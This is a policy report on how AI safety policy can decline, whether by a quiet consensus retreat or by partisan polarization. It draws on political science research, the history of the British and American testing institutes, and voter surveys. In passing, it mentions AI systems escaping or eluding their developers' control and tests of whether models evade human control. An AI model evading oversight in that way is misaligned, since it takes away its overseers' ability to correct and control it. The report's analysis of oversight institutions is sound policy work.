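# Retreat by consensus and partisan polarization as risks to AI safety policy

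## Two ways AI safety policy can lose ground

AI safety policy consists of the laws, public institutions and agreements with companies that governments use to try to limit the harm advanced AI might do. These harms include AI-assisted hacking, engineered pathogens and systems that escape their developers' control. Most of this policy is recent. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, the subject reached mainstream politics in 2023, the year of the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. Around that time, Britain and then the United States set up public institutes to test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

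AI safety policy can lose ground in two ways. In a retreat by consensus, the main parties all give safety less priority, so none of them objects when a testing programme shrinks or a promised bill never appears. In partisan polarization, the parties take opposed positions on safety and their supporters follow them. The two may look alike for a while, since the rules get weaker in both cases. They may differ a good deal after a serious AI incident, when it is an open question whether safety policy is easier to rebuild where every party had dropped it or where the parties had been fighting over it.

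Consensus retreat and polarization can each make safety policy easier to revive in one way and harder in another. If every party has dropped the subject, no politician has to reverse a position to return to it, but the government may have nobody left who knows how to test a model. If the parties have been fighting over it, one of them has probably kept a programme and people who can argue for it. But the other has spent years telling its voters that the programme is a mistake, so after an incident it faces an awkward choice between changing its mind and explaining the incident away.

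### Party distance and salience

*Reacting to the politicization of trade policy* (Dür, Hamilton and De Bièvre, 2023) calls an issue politicized only when both salience and contestation are high. It defines salience by the number of actors who see an issue as a collective problem that needs a political solution, and contestation as the mobilisation of opposition to a policy. Journalists tend to call an issue "politicized" without distinguishing how much people care from how much they disagree.

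They treat public attention and opposition as largely independent and give an example of each combination. The response to a flood draws wide attention, but hardly anyone disputes that first aid and electricity come first. Vaccine mandates during the coronavirus pandemic had both wide attention and well-organised opponents. Autonomous weapons worry experts and campaigners but so far have not worried the public much. A routine procurement decision attracts neither attention nor opposition.

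The scheme needs some adjustment for AI safety. Contestation can come from anyone, including a trade association or a campaign group, but the question here is about political parties. From here on, we therefore replace contestation with the distance between the main parties' positions, as shown in their manifestos, votes and speeches. We keep salience, meaning the attention that voters and politicians give to AI safety compared with other issues. Combining the two measures gives four cases, illustrated here with invented examples.

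| | Parties close together | Parties far apart |
|---|---|---|
| **High salience** | Shared support: after an attack on hospital computers, government and opposition vote together for compulsory model testing. | Open polarization: one party campaigns for compulsory testing and the other promises to abolish the testing agency. |
| **Low salience** | Retreat by consensus: the testing agency loses half its budget and no party mentions it at the election. | Low-attention party split: a committee divides on party lines over a testing bill that few voters have heard of. |

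Distance in the table shows how far apart the parties are, but not what they support. Parties could all campaign prominently on scrapping safety rules because they cost too much. That would count as high salience and short distance, but "shared support" would be the wrong name for it. Similarly, low salience and short distance amount to a retreat only when the priority of safety is falling, since plenty of public laboratories are funded every year without attention from any party. Placing a country in the table therefore requires the direction of movement as well as the two measures.

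Both measures are also matters of degree, and Dür and colleagues admit that it is hard to say exactly where one type of issue ends and another begins. A party split that gets little attention therefore needs particular care, because it can be mistaken for a retreat by consensus, which newspapers also cover little. An incident will probably raise attention faster than it changes party positions, so if the parties already disagree, the likely result is open polarization.

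### Why real countries are mixtures

No country fits neatly into one cell, partly because "AI safety" covers many separate issues, each with its own party politics. The German Marshall Fund paper finds that American politicians fight over the parts of AI safety that touch on race and gender, such as discriminatory model behaviour, while both parties broadly support openness about AI incidents and a ban on deepfake intimate images.

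Another reason is that different levels and branches of government act separately. While officials in Washington were dropping the word "safety", nine American states had passed or were considering transparency laws for AI developers. By the German Marshall Fund's count, Democrats had proposed four of the nine bills, Republicans had proposed four, and one had sponsors from both parties. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously in June 2026 to write the federal testing centre into law.

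Parliaments can also keep working on an issue that ministers have neglected. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. A committee like this one, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, can be a champion, meaning a party, faction or official body that keeps pressing for safety policy. Even if party leaders retreat by consensus, a champion may remain on the back benches.

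### What a safety body does, and what it rests on

A safety body is a public organisation that tests, monitors or regulates frontier AI. Its core work is testing. Before a company releases a model, the body's staff try to make it do dangerous things under controlled conditions, such as helping with a biological weapon or breaking into a mock computer network. They then report their findings to the company and the government. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a register of national AI policies, describes Britain's institute as testing models before and after release, building benchmarks, researching risks such as deception by AI systems, and contributing to international standards.

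When the institute was new, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two main reasons for governments to pay for more such tests, even though companies run their own. Developers' own safety research follows no common standard of quality, and tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The paper added that governments cannot write effective rules for a technology they do not understand.

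AISI tests models but is not a regulator. The Commons committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will show it new models, disclose incidents or act when its assessment differs from theirs. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues for making AISI independent of ministers while leaving it without regulatory power. A government can therefore change a body's independence, powers or legal footing separately.

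A body's legal footing is the kind of decision that created it. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of a government department, so a minister can rename it, give it new tasks or a new head, or close it without a vote in Parliament. The British government renamed the institute in February 2025 without passing a law, and the minister, Peter Kyle, addressed Parliament in a written statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Four months later, the US Commerce Department likewise renamed the American institute and announced a new mission for it.

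A statute makes changes of this sort harder. To abolish a body created by statute, or to remove one of its statutory duties, a government has to pass another law, which takes time and gives opponents a public occasion to object. The protection varies by country. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get past a filibuster, so a narrow majority usually cannot repeal much on its own. A British government with a solid Commons majority can repeal nearly anything if it is willing to set aside the parliamentary time. The British government once committed to putting AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, but in November 2026 the Commons committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

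Statutes protect less than their advocates sometimes suggest. A legislature can leave a body's founding law in place and still underfund it. The bill that the House committee approved would authorise $20 million a year for the American centre from 2027 to 2032, compared with the up to $10 million that Congress provided for 2026, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately. A law can also make a mistake harder to correct. Roll Call reported that the bill's own sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought $20 million was too little and wanted to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. He withdrew his amendments on both points because nobody yet knew the right numbers. If the bill had become law in that form, lifting the cap would have required another act of Congress.

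A less obvious drawback of preventing a minister from closing a body overnight is that it could also prevent the minister from enlarging it overnight, a power that might be very valuable after an incident.

### Measuring recoverability

Recoverability is how likely a government is to restore a weakened safety policy or body, how fast it can do so, and how long the repair lasts. Nobody can observe recoverability directly, so five things that an outsider can at least partly observe serve as proxies.

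Staff and expertise come first because they are slow to replace. A finance ministry can restore a budget in one year, but evaluators who have left for better-paid jobs at AI companies may not come back. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call technical staff AISI's most critical asset and note that it recruited them on lower salaries than the private sector offers. The number of people who have recently tested a frontier model is a more useful figure than total headcount, which can conceal it. Leadership turnover is easier to see. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had lost two directors since April, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A body that stops publishing may still be testing in private, but outsiders cannot check.

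The second measure is the body's legal basis, which includes whether a statute exists, what the law requires the body to do and whom it answers to. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the White House had recently asked staff at the American centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that this would soften the centre's findings. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, which is a reason to record the reporting line separately from the budget.

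An institute can lose access to companies' models even if nothing else about it changes. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, and Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The Trump administration then reversed the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the interruption lasted 17 days. It had nothing to do with British party politics, and AISI had no legal power to make the companies share anything.

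A British law might have helped somewhat. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory access powers among its ten gaps, but it also notes that most of the firms building the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would still be asking an American company to choose between two governments.

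Measuring the time from shock to action requires a rule for when to start and stop the clock. It makes sense to start it when officials learn of the incident or the sudden jump in capability, and to stop it when a company or public body has to behave differently. Speeches and reviews should not stop it. Nor would a voluntary pact like the one under which President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" in September 2026, after reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control. ABC News noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The October 9 announcement by Trump's AI task force that developers must report security incidents comes closer to action, though how close depends on what happens to a company that doesn't report them.

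The last measure is whether a policy survives the next change of government. A new rule may work well for two years and disappear when the government that made it loses office. Both the British and the American institutes outlived the governments that founded them, but under new names and with altered missions. So an observer should check whether the body still performs the same tests and whether anyone still has to respond to the results. Otherwise the observer will count policy drift as a success. Policy drift occurs when a body stays formally in place but loses its effect as the world changes around it.

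Staff, legal basis and access are visible before any incident, so they can be used to make forecasts. Speed and survival can be seen only afterwards, and AI policy has few completed cases, which makes older fields such as bank regulation useful comparisons.

### One agency, two outcomes

Suppose a country has a Model Testing Office with 60 evaluators and an annual budget of 40 million. A new government loses interest and cuts the budget to 20 million, and the opposition says nothing. Now suppose there are two versions of this office that have the same budget but differ in almost every other way.

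| | Office under a statute | Office inside a ministry |
|---|---|---|
| **Budget after the cut** | 20 million | 20 million |
| **Staff and expertise** | 40 evaluators stay; the office cancels grants and conferences instead | 15 evaluators stay; the minister moves money to promoting AI in business |
| **Legal basis** | An act requires tests for biological and chemical risks | The minister sets the tasks and can change them at will |
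| **Access to models** | All five leading developers must provide models | Three of the five still cooperate |
| **Time from shock to action** | Four months | Seven months |
| **Next change of government** | The office survives with half the money | The new minister closes it |

The shock is an AI agent that breaks into the computers of several hospitals. The minister responsible for the ministry office adds cyberattacks to its tasks the next morning and doubles its budget within the week. But its fifteen people cannot do the work, two developers take months to rejoin talks, and the government has no basis for a new rule until the seventh month. The statutory office has the people and the models on the first day, and could have started that afternoon if the incident had involved a pathogen. But the act covers only biological and chemical risks, and the legislature needs nearly four months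 to amend it.

Two years later a party hostile to AI regulation wins the election. It closes the ministry office by announcement. It also wants to close the statutory office, but its majority is thin and repealing the act would take weeks of debate, so it halves the office's budget instead. The office keeps testing models, but from two developers a year instead of five.

The statute produced only some of these differences. Much of the gap in speed arose because the ministry office lost 25 evaluators whom the statutory office kept, and a minister could have kept them without a law. With 40 evaluators and five cooperative developers, the ministry office would have responded to the hospital attack faster than the statutory one, but the next government could still have closed the ministry office by announcement.

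## How parties come to drop safety together

When the government in the invented country halved the budget of the Model Testing Office, the opposition said nothing, even though attacking cuts is a large part of an opposition's job. Political scientists have several explanations for why a party would stay silent. Most come from studies of presidential campaigns, green parties and company takeovers, so each needs some checking before we apply it to AI.

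### Growth is a goal every party shares

A popular model of elections, developed by the economist Anthony Downs in the 1950s, places voters and parties along a line from left to right and assumes that voters choose the nearest party. The political scientist Donald Stokes objected in *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963) that the model fits real voters badly, partly because many issues have no such line. He distinguished position issues, on which voters want different things, from valence issues, such as unemployment and corruption, on which practically all voters want the same outcome and parties compete over which of them looks more likely to deliver it.

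One subject can contain both valence and position issues. *Party strategies* (Magyar, Wagner and Zur, 2023) gives the economy as an example. Every voter prefers a strong economy to a weak one, so the state of the economy is a valence issue, but whether to strengthen it by raising or cutting taxes is a position issue.

AI safety is a valence issue too, since nobody wants an engineered pandemic. Economic growth is one as well, and voters can observe it much more easily. They see growth in their wages, but they don't see the disasters that testing prevents. If ministers come to believe that testing rules drive away investment, they have to trade safety against growth, and they will usually choose growth because voters can see it. The opposition faces the same trade-off because it hopes to be in office soon.

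Parties are probably most likely to drop safety together where they already agree on a good deal. Green (2007), in *When Voters and Parties Agree*, argues that British politics became a contest over competence because the major parties and the voters had converged on the main left-right questions. A party that wants to look competent at running the economy has little reason to be seen obstructing a promising industry. Each party can make this calculation on its own, so they can retreat together without a secret agreement.

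But this explains only part of the opposition's silence. Whether safety rules slow growth is a position issue, and an ambitious party could argue that they do not, for example because hospitals will not buy untested AI systems. Something must also discourage parties from making that argument.

### Why no party raises the subject

In *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* (1996), John Petrocik argued that candidates stress the issues on which voters trust their party more than its rivals, and avoid the others. An American Democrat, for example, would rather fight an election about health care than about taxes. When voters don't clearly trust one party most on AI safety, a party that raises the issue puts effort into publicising it without knowing which party will gain votes.

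Issue ownership is only part of the explanation, because parties often talk about issues their rivals own. Christoffer Green-Pedersen and Peter Mortensen, who studied the Danish parliament, attributed this to a shared agenda, a rough ranking of issues that every serious party has to address. In their account, governments have to respond to whatever is on the agenda, while opposition parties have more freedom to pursue the issues that suit them. An opposition is therefore well placed to put AI safety on the agenda, but it is also free to leave it off, in which case the government does not have to respond.

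*The Revelation Incentive for Issue Engagement in Campaigns* models the same behaviour mathematically. In the model, a party can gain from stressing even an unpopular policy, because this reveals its position to the minority of voters who agree with it and care a lot about the issue. When an issue is highly salient, there are enough such voters that all the parties end up discussing it.

The same incentive is weak when few voters care about AI safety. Suppose one voter in a hundred might switch parties over AI safety and twenty in a hundred might switch over hospital waiting times. A week of campaigning on hospitals then reaches twenty times as many persuadable voters, and even a party that sincerely worries about AI will probably spend the week on hospitals. Newspapers then have less to report about AI safety, and fewer voters come to think of it as a political question. This gives the party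 even less reason to raise it at the next election, so the issue can stay out of campaigns even if nobody is trying to keep it out.

### Ignoring, copying or attacking

Bonnie Meguid, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, studied how main parties respond when a small party grows up around a new issue such as the environment or immigration. Meguid (2008), in *Position, Salience, and Ownership*, argues that main parties can move towards the newcomer or away from it, and can also change how much attention the issue gets and which party owns it. She distinguishes three strategies.

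| Strategy | What the main party does | Attention to the issue | Expected effect on the small party |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dismissive** | Ignores the issue | Falls | Loses votes as the issue comes to seem unimportant |
| **Accommodative** | Adopts the small party's position | Rises | Loses votes to the main party |
| **Adversarial** | Attacks the small party's position | Rises | Gains votes as the issue's recognised owner |

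Meguid (2005) tested the theory in *Competition Between Unequals*, using votes for green and radical right parties in 17 western European countries from 1970 to 2000. The main parties' strategies explained how well the small parties did better than electoral rules or social conditions did, and better than the standard model in which parties only change position.

Britain's Greens show how accommodation works. They won 14.9% of the vote in the 1989 European election, and both main parties then tried to look as green as possible. According to *Why New Political Parties Sizzle or Fizzle* (2008), a summary of Meguid's book from her university, Labour eventually took over the issue and the Green vote declined. A main party can instead use the adversarial strategy to build up a small rival and so hurt the other main party. In the 2000 American presidential election, a Republican group did this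 more directly by paying for advertisements that praised the environmental record of Ralph Nader, the Green candidate, whose voters came mostly from the Democrats.

In this report's terms, accommodation by all the main parties produces shared support for safety, an adversarial response from one of them produces polarization, and dismissal by all of them produces a retreat by consensus. The comparison is imperfect because there is no AI safety party of any size. Main parties that dismiss AI safety are ignoring researchers, campaigners and a few of their own members, none of whom can win 14.9% of the vote, so dismissal should carry less electoral risk than it did in Meguid's cases.

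Meguid also measured what happened to small parties, not to the policies they wanted, and the two can differ. The British Greens lost votes when Labour copied them, but a much larger party was now willing to talk about their issue. For people who care more about AI testing than about who gets the credit, accommodation could be a very good outcome, whereas dismissal harms both the small party and its cause.

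Accommodation also may not weaken the small party. Across western European elections from 1976 to 2017, radical right parties did not generally lose votes when main parties moved towards them on immigration. That finding may not transfer to AI safety, which is less divisive than immigration, but it is a reason not to assume that Meguid's results always hold.

Founding an AI safety party might make the main parties even quieter about AI safety. *Niche Party Success and Mainstream Party Policy Shifts* predicts that main parties will talk less about the environment when greens do well, because nearly everyone values the environment and any mention of it helps the party voters most associate with it. Labour and the Conservatives talked more about it in 1989, so the prediction doesn't hold everywhere. Still, if voters came to associate AI safety with a small party, its larger rivals might have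 a new reason to avoid the subject.

### Who decides when nobody is watching

When parties have stopped discussing AI safety, government officials still negotiate access to models, write technical standards and decide how much to spend on testing. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied who wins in such conditions by comparing rules on hostile company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He found that organised managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as the public paid little attention, whichever party was in power.

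Managers had money for lobbying, but Culpepper gave more weight to their expertise. Takeover law is complicated, so legislators and journalists deferred to the people who dealt with it every day, and governments often left the drafting to committees on which business was well represented. These advantages shrank when an issue became salient, as executive pay did in several countries, because politicians with angry voters to satisfy soon stop deferring to company lawyers.

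Frontier AI seems a good candidate for quiet politics. The companies know more about their own models than any ministry does, and much of their cooperation with governments is voluntary. Even if the public pays plenty of attention to AI in general, it may pay almost none to the terms on which a company lets officials test a model. The relevant measure is therefore public attention to the particular decision.

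Managers mostly agreed in disliking hostile takeovers, whereas AI companies disagree about regulation, and some have asked for more of it. We therefore can't predict the resulting AI safety rules from business influence alone. Low public attention can also help a safety body, since officials may find it easier to fund a laboratory that no politician has thought of attacking. But it makes the outcome depend heavily on a small number of people, some of whom have a commercial interest in it.

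Companies may not need to win an argument. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised researchers who measured power by who won open disputes, because people also exercise power by keeping disputes from arising. Their example was a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then sits in silence. The professor may fear looking disloyal, expect no support, or assume that a committee would bury any reform.

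Bachrach and Baratz called the result a non-decision. A member of parliament with a draft bill on compulsory testing could easily be in the professor's position. The member worries about seeming hostile to growth, can find no co-sponsors and knows that the government controls the timetable. The member never introduces the bill, so nobody has to vote against it. Likewise, because Labour has long delayed its AI bill, British politicians have not had to vote for or against one.

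Suppression is hard to prove. Nearly every conceivable law has failed to reach a vote, mostly because nobody wanted it, so a researcher could claim to find suppressed bills everywhere. Bachrach and Baratz later accepted that if an observer can find no conflict, open or hidden, the presumption should be that people agree with how things are. To show that AI safety measures were suppressed, a researcher therefore has to find somebody who wanted a decision and gave up, such as an official whose proposal a minister shelved or a legislator who withdrew an amendment.

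### Why public support does not prevent it

It is surprising that parties drop safety together, because voters say they care about it when asked. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), Lundgren and Tallberg report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 overall, 5.54 in the United Kingdom and 5.40 in the United States.

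The main part of the survey was an experiment in which each respondent saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each one affected respondents' choices.

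People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. This effect was roughly four times as large as that of either of the proposals' other two features. Respondents in all seven countries leaned towards safety, most strongly in Britain, Germany and the United States, although the preference was not statistically significant in China. Left-wing and right-wing respondents hardly differed.

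Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that governments which put innovation first may meet public resistance. Their experiment is only weak evidence for this, because every choice was between two proposals about AI. Respondents did not have to choose between AI testing and shorter hospital queues, or say whether a party's position on AI would change their vote. A party can safely ignore even a nearly universal preference if it has little effect on how people vote.

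Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" survey respondents, who combined high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of the three. The effect of a safety aim was 8.5 points smaller among the elite respondents. Politicians, senior officials and company lobbyists mostly come from this part of society, so they may underestimate how much other people want safety. However, the comparison was exploratory, meaning that Lundgren and Tallberg had not registered it in advance, and well-paid managers may not share the views of cabinet ministers. The elite respondents were also 8.6 points more inclined than the others to prefer rules made by governments over rules made by technology firms, which suggests that they do not simply want to leave everything to the companies.

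If voters already favour safety, a politician might be able to turn that preference into pressure by talking about it. The closest experimental evidence is about jobs. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper from the ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin, reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Among respondents who read no political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on the subject. The other respondents first read a statement by a fictitious politician that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects.

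| Statement | Change in share wanting intervention | Change in share willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimistic** | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| **Balanced** | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| **Pessimistic** | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The statements changed what people wanted from politicians, but none of them made people more willing to act. Battiston and colleagues summarise this as politicization reducing mobilization, which is right for two of the three statements. The exception is the pessimistic statement, which had no significant effect on signing and is presumably closer to how a politician campaigning for AI safety would sound. The balanced statement had the largest negative effect. It promised both to promote AI and to protect workers, which is how cautious ministers tend to talk about AI.

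The effects were small, and the differences in policy preferences had disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later. It is also easy to promise to sign a petition, and only about 3% of the sample signed on the petition website. More importantly, the fictitious politician had no party, and nobody argued back. The experiment therefore tests a single speech, not a long public fight between parties, which might mobilise people much more. Still, it suggests why a party strategist who saw similar numbers would advise talking about something else.

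### When dropping safety is reasonable

Politicians can also have good reasons for giving safety less priority. Governments have limited money and attention, and a war or a banking crisis may deserve both. Suppose evaluators spend two years testing whether AI models help novices make pathogens and find much less danger than expected. Moving some of the budget to hospital cybersecurity would then be a sensible response to evidence. If every party agreed to the move, it would be a defensible retreat by consensus.

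Waiting can also be reasonable. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties hesitate to take positions on AI because nobody knows who its long-term winners and losers will be. A party that picks a policy too early may have to defend it after the facts have changed. Safety rules carry the same risk, since they can easily become outdated as new models replace the ones they were written for.

The strongest argument for a quiet retreat is that it creates few committed enemies. No politician has built a career on abolishing model testing, so none has to back down when it returns. But companies that have grown used to voluntary arrangements may resist binding ones, even without any party's help. Bringing safety measures back also takes supporters, and someone has to notice when the reasons for giving safety less priority no longer hold. In a field that changes as fast as AI, this could happen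 within months, and if every party has moved on, nobody may be responsible for checking.

One can ask a government what evidence would change its mind. Others can examine a minister's decision to drop a programme if the minister publishes the test results, explains where the money is going and names a finding that would bring the programme back, but not if the minister simply stops mentioning it.

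### Telling a retreat from a change of wording

The renaming of the British and American institutes is weak evidence of a retreat. An official may replace "safety" with "security" because the finance ministry prefers the word, while the same people keep running the same tests. A government may also keep "safety" in its speeches while its testers leave, which is one way policy drift can begin.

Comparing the tests a body runs before and after the change is much more informative. If the body still tests for cyberattacks and pathogens but has stopped testing whether models evade human control, the government has retreated on that danger but not on the others. It also helps to break down the budget, because total spending may rise while the amount for testing falls, especially if the body has also taken on the job of promoting AI to business.

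A vaguer promise can also be a sign of retreat, because a minister who intends to keep a promise usually gives a date. A bill that was due "this session" and is now due "when parliamentary time allows" has become a lower priority, even if nobody has cancelled it. Governments postpone bills for many reasons, so a delay alone is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence if ministers have found time for other technology bills in the meantime.

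None of this shows that the retreat is by consensus, which depends on whether the opposition wants the programme back. Its manifesto, amendments and questions to ministers will show whether it does. If it tried to restore the money and lost the vote, the parties disagree, even if newspapers barely covered it. If it had the opportunity and did nothing, that is better evidence of a shared retreat than anything the government has said.

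Records of ministers' meetings can help identify quiet politics. A year of meetings with AI companies and none with outside safety researchers would be suspicious, although the researchers might never have asked for one. If they had asked, or had submitted a proposal and received no answer, the evidence would be stronger, because there would have been a conflict for somebody to keep off the agenda.

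All of these signs are less reliable in the weeks after a renaming, because the staff, contracts and test schedules are mostly left over from the previous policy. Even a government that means to abandon testing will appear to be continuing it. The first full budget after the change is better evidence, since by then ministers have had to decide whether to keep funding the tests.

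## How safety becomes a party-political issue

A quiet retreat can last only while no leading politician sees an advantage in taking a side on AI safety. Once one of them does, the parties may divide over it, even though nearly all their voters want AI to be safe. Political scientists have studied how this happened to other issues, and there are already a few examples involving AI in American state legislatures.

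### Voters take cues from leaders

Most people have never had to decide how a government should test AI models, so when a pollster asks, they put an answer together on the spot. The political scientist John Zaller built a theory of public opinion on this observation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argues that people answer from whatever considerations come to mind, most of which they got from politicians, journalists and experts, whom he calls elites. People who follow politics are more likely to hear an elite message. Those who hear it accept it unless they notice that it conflicts with their existing loyalties, and an elite cue such as "Republicans oppose this bill" helps them notice the conflict.

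The theory predicts that when leaders disagree, well-informed people will divide most sharply, because they are the ones who hear the cues. Zaller found this pattern in American opinion on the Vietnam War. In 1964, when leaders of both parties mostly supported the war, attentive liberals and conservatives supported it too. By 1970, many liberal leaders had turned against it and attentive liberals had followed them, while liberals and conservatives who paid little attention to politics differed much less from each other.

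In an experiment published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students descriptions of welfare programmes and told them which party backed each one. Liberal students supported even a harsh programme if they believed that Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported even a lavish one if they believed that Republicans did. If people judge AI policy the same way, a safety programme could lose the support of half the electorate without anyone changing their mind about the danger.

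Some evidence suggests that party already affects opinion on AI. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found that Democrats were more supportive of AI development than Republicans. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracks American opinion daily, found that Republicans were more supportive from December 2024, the month after they won the presidency and both houses of Congress. This reversal suggests that people's support for a powerful technology may depend on how much power their own party has. The change could come from leaders' cues or from a reasonable belief that AI is safer when people one trusts are in charge of it, and monthly averages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

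By September 2026 many Republicans had not formed a view of Donald Trump's record on AI. *Trump and AI*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters that month, found that 40% of Republicans approved of his handling of AI policy, 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure. Among Democrats, 86% disapproved and 10% were unsure. Democrats seem to have taken Trump's name as a cue, while many Republicans seem to have been waiting for a cue or uncomfortable with the one they had heard.

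### Joining an existing quarrel

*Issue Evolution* (1989), by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, traces how race became a party issue in the United States. In the 1950s the parties in Congress differed little on civil rights, and a larger share of Republicans than of Democrats voted for the Civil Rights Act of 1964. But Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate that year, voted against the act, and Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic president, signed it. Party activists followed the politicians, and ordinary voters took years to catch up.

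Carmines and Stimson thought that such realignments were rare, and that most new issues either fade or get absorbed into existing party disputes. Absorption seems more likely for AI safety, because American parties already disagree about business regulation, policing, race and China. Voters can have an opinion on whether the federal government should regulate companies without knowing what a model evaluation is.

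In earlier work, Carmines and Stimson also distinguished "easy" issues, which people can respond to from the gut, from "hard" ones, which require technical knowledge. The terms on which officials test a model are a very hard issue. Whether machines should take people's jobs is a much easier one, so ordinary voters may first take sides on AI over jobs.

Sophie Borwein and four colleagues looked for early signs of such a fight. Their study, listed before publication as *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about whom AI would help and whom it would hurt. The questions covered prices, product quality and jobs, including whether AI would assist workers or replace them. The researchers grouped respondents by their pattern of answers, using a statistical method called latent class analysis, and found four sets of beliefs.

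*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes two of these groups. Optimists expected AI to assist workers and lower prices, and favoured retraining and help for people changing industries. People who saw AI as a threat expected companies to replace workers and harm consumers, and preferred policies to delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans. These beliefs already lined up with party preferences, which an ambitious politician could exploit.

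Still, the survey was taken at only one point in time, and some responses to job losses may have wide support. Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* reports that support for retraining cuts across party lines. A party fight about jobs also wouldn't necessarily divide voters over pathogens or loss of control. But a politician who had promised to free AI companies from labour rules might find it hard to support other rules for them.

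### What split state legislatures

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) is the most detailed study of how AI bills become partisan. It combines a survey of state legislators with case studies of laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022.

In December 2021 the researchers emailed a questionnaire to all 7,355 state legislators and heard back from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all legislators. Only about 43 respondents were Democrats, so party differences of a few points mean very little. Legislators who answer an email about AI are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

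Respondents agreed more about the problem than about the remedy. About 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than fairly easy to address. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation to lighter oversight, compared with only 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI. This gap should concern anyone who runs a safety body, because such bodies consist mostly of government expertise in AI.

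The four case studies cover five laws, because Illinois legislated twice on hiring.

| Law | Main requirement | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| **Idaho, 2019** | Public access to documents about software that assesses defendants' risk before trial | Unanimously in favour |
| **Illinois, 2019** | Employers must notify job applicants and get their consent before AI reviews video interviews | Both parties in favour |
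| **Illinois, 2021** | Employers that rely only on AI to choose whom to interview in person must report applicants' race and ethnicity | A small group of Republicans against |
| **Colorado, 2021** | Insurers must test their own pricing systems and report the results | Party-line vote |
| **Colorado, 2022** | Police and public schools must pause purchases of facial recognition tools | Republicans divided |

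Jacobson and colleagues identify four triggers that can divide parties, one of which is how legislators define the problem. Supporters of the Idaho bill first presented it as a protection against racial bias in the software, and opponents replied that the bias was speculative. The Republican sponsor then stressed transparency instead and dropped a requirement that developers show that their tools are free of bias. The bill, which had barely gotten out of committee, passed with no votes against it.

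The choice of policy tool can also turn safety into a party-political issue. In Illinois, Republicans were comfortable with a rule requiring employers to tell applicants what was happening to them. When Democrats later wanted employers to report data on race, some Republicans considered this an unacceptable burden on small businesses, although neither rule had enforcement provisions.

The parties also respond to who gets involved in a bill. At the Colorado hearings on insurance, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the developer Clearview AI. Businesses sometimes support regulation. In Idaho, the trade association for bail insurers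 helped draft the bill because the software threatened its members' income by letting more defendants go home without bail.

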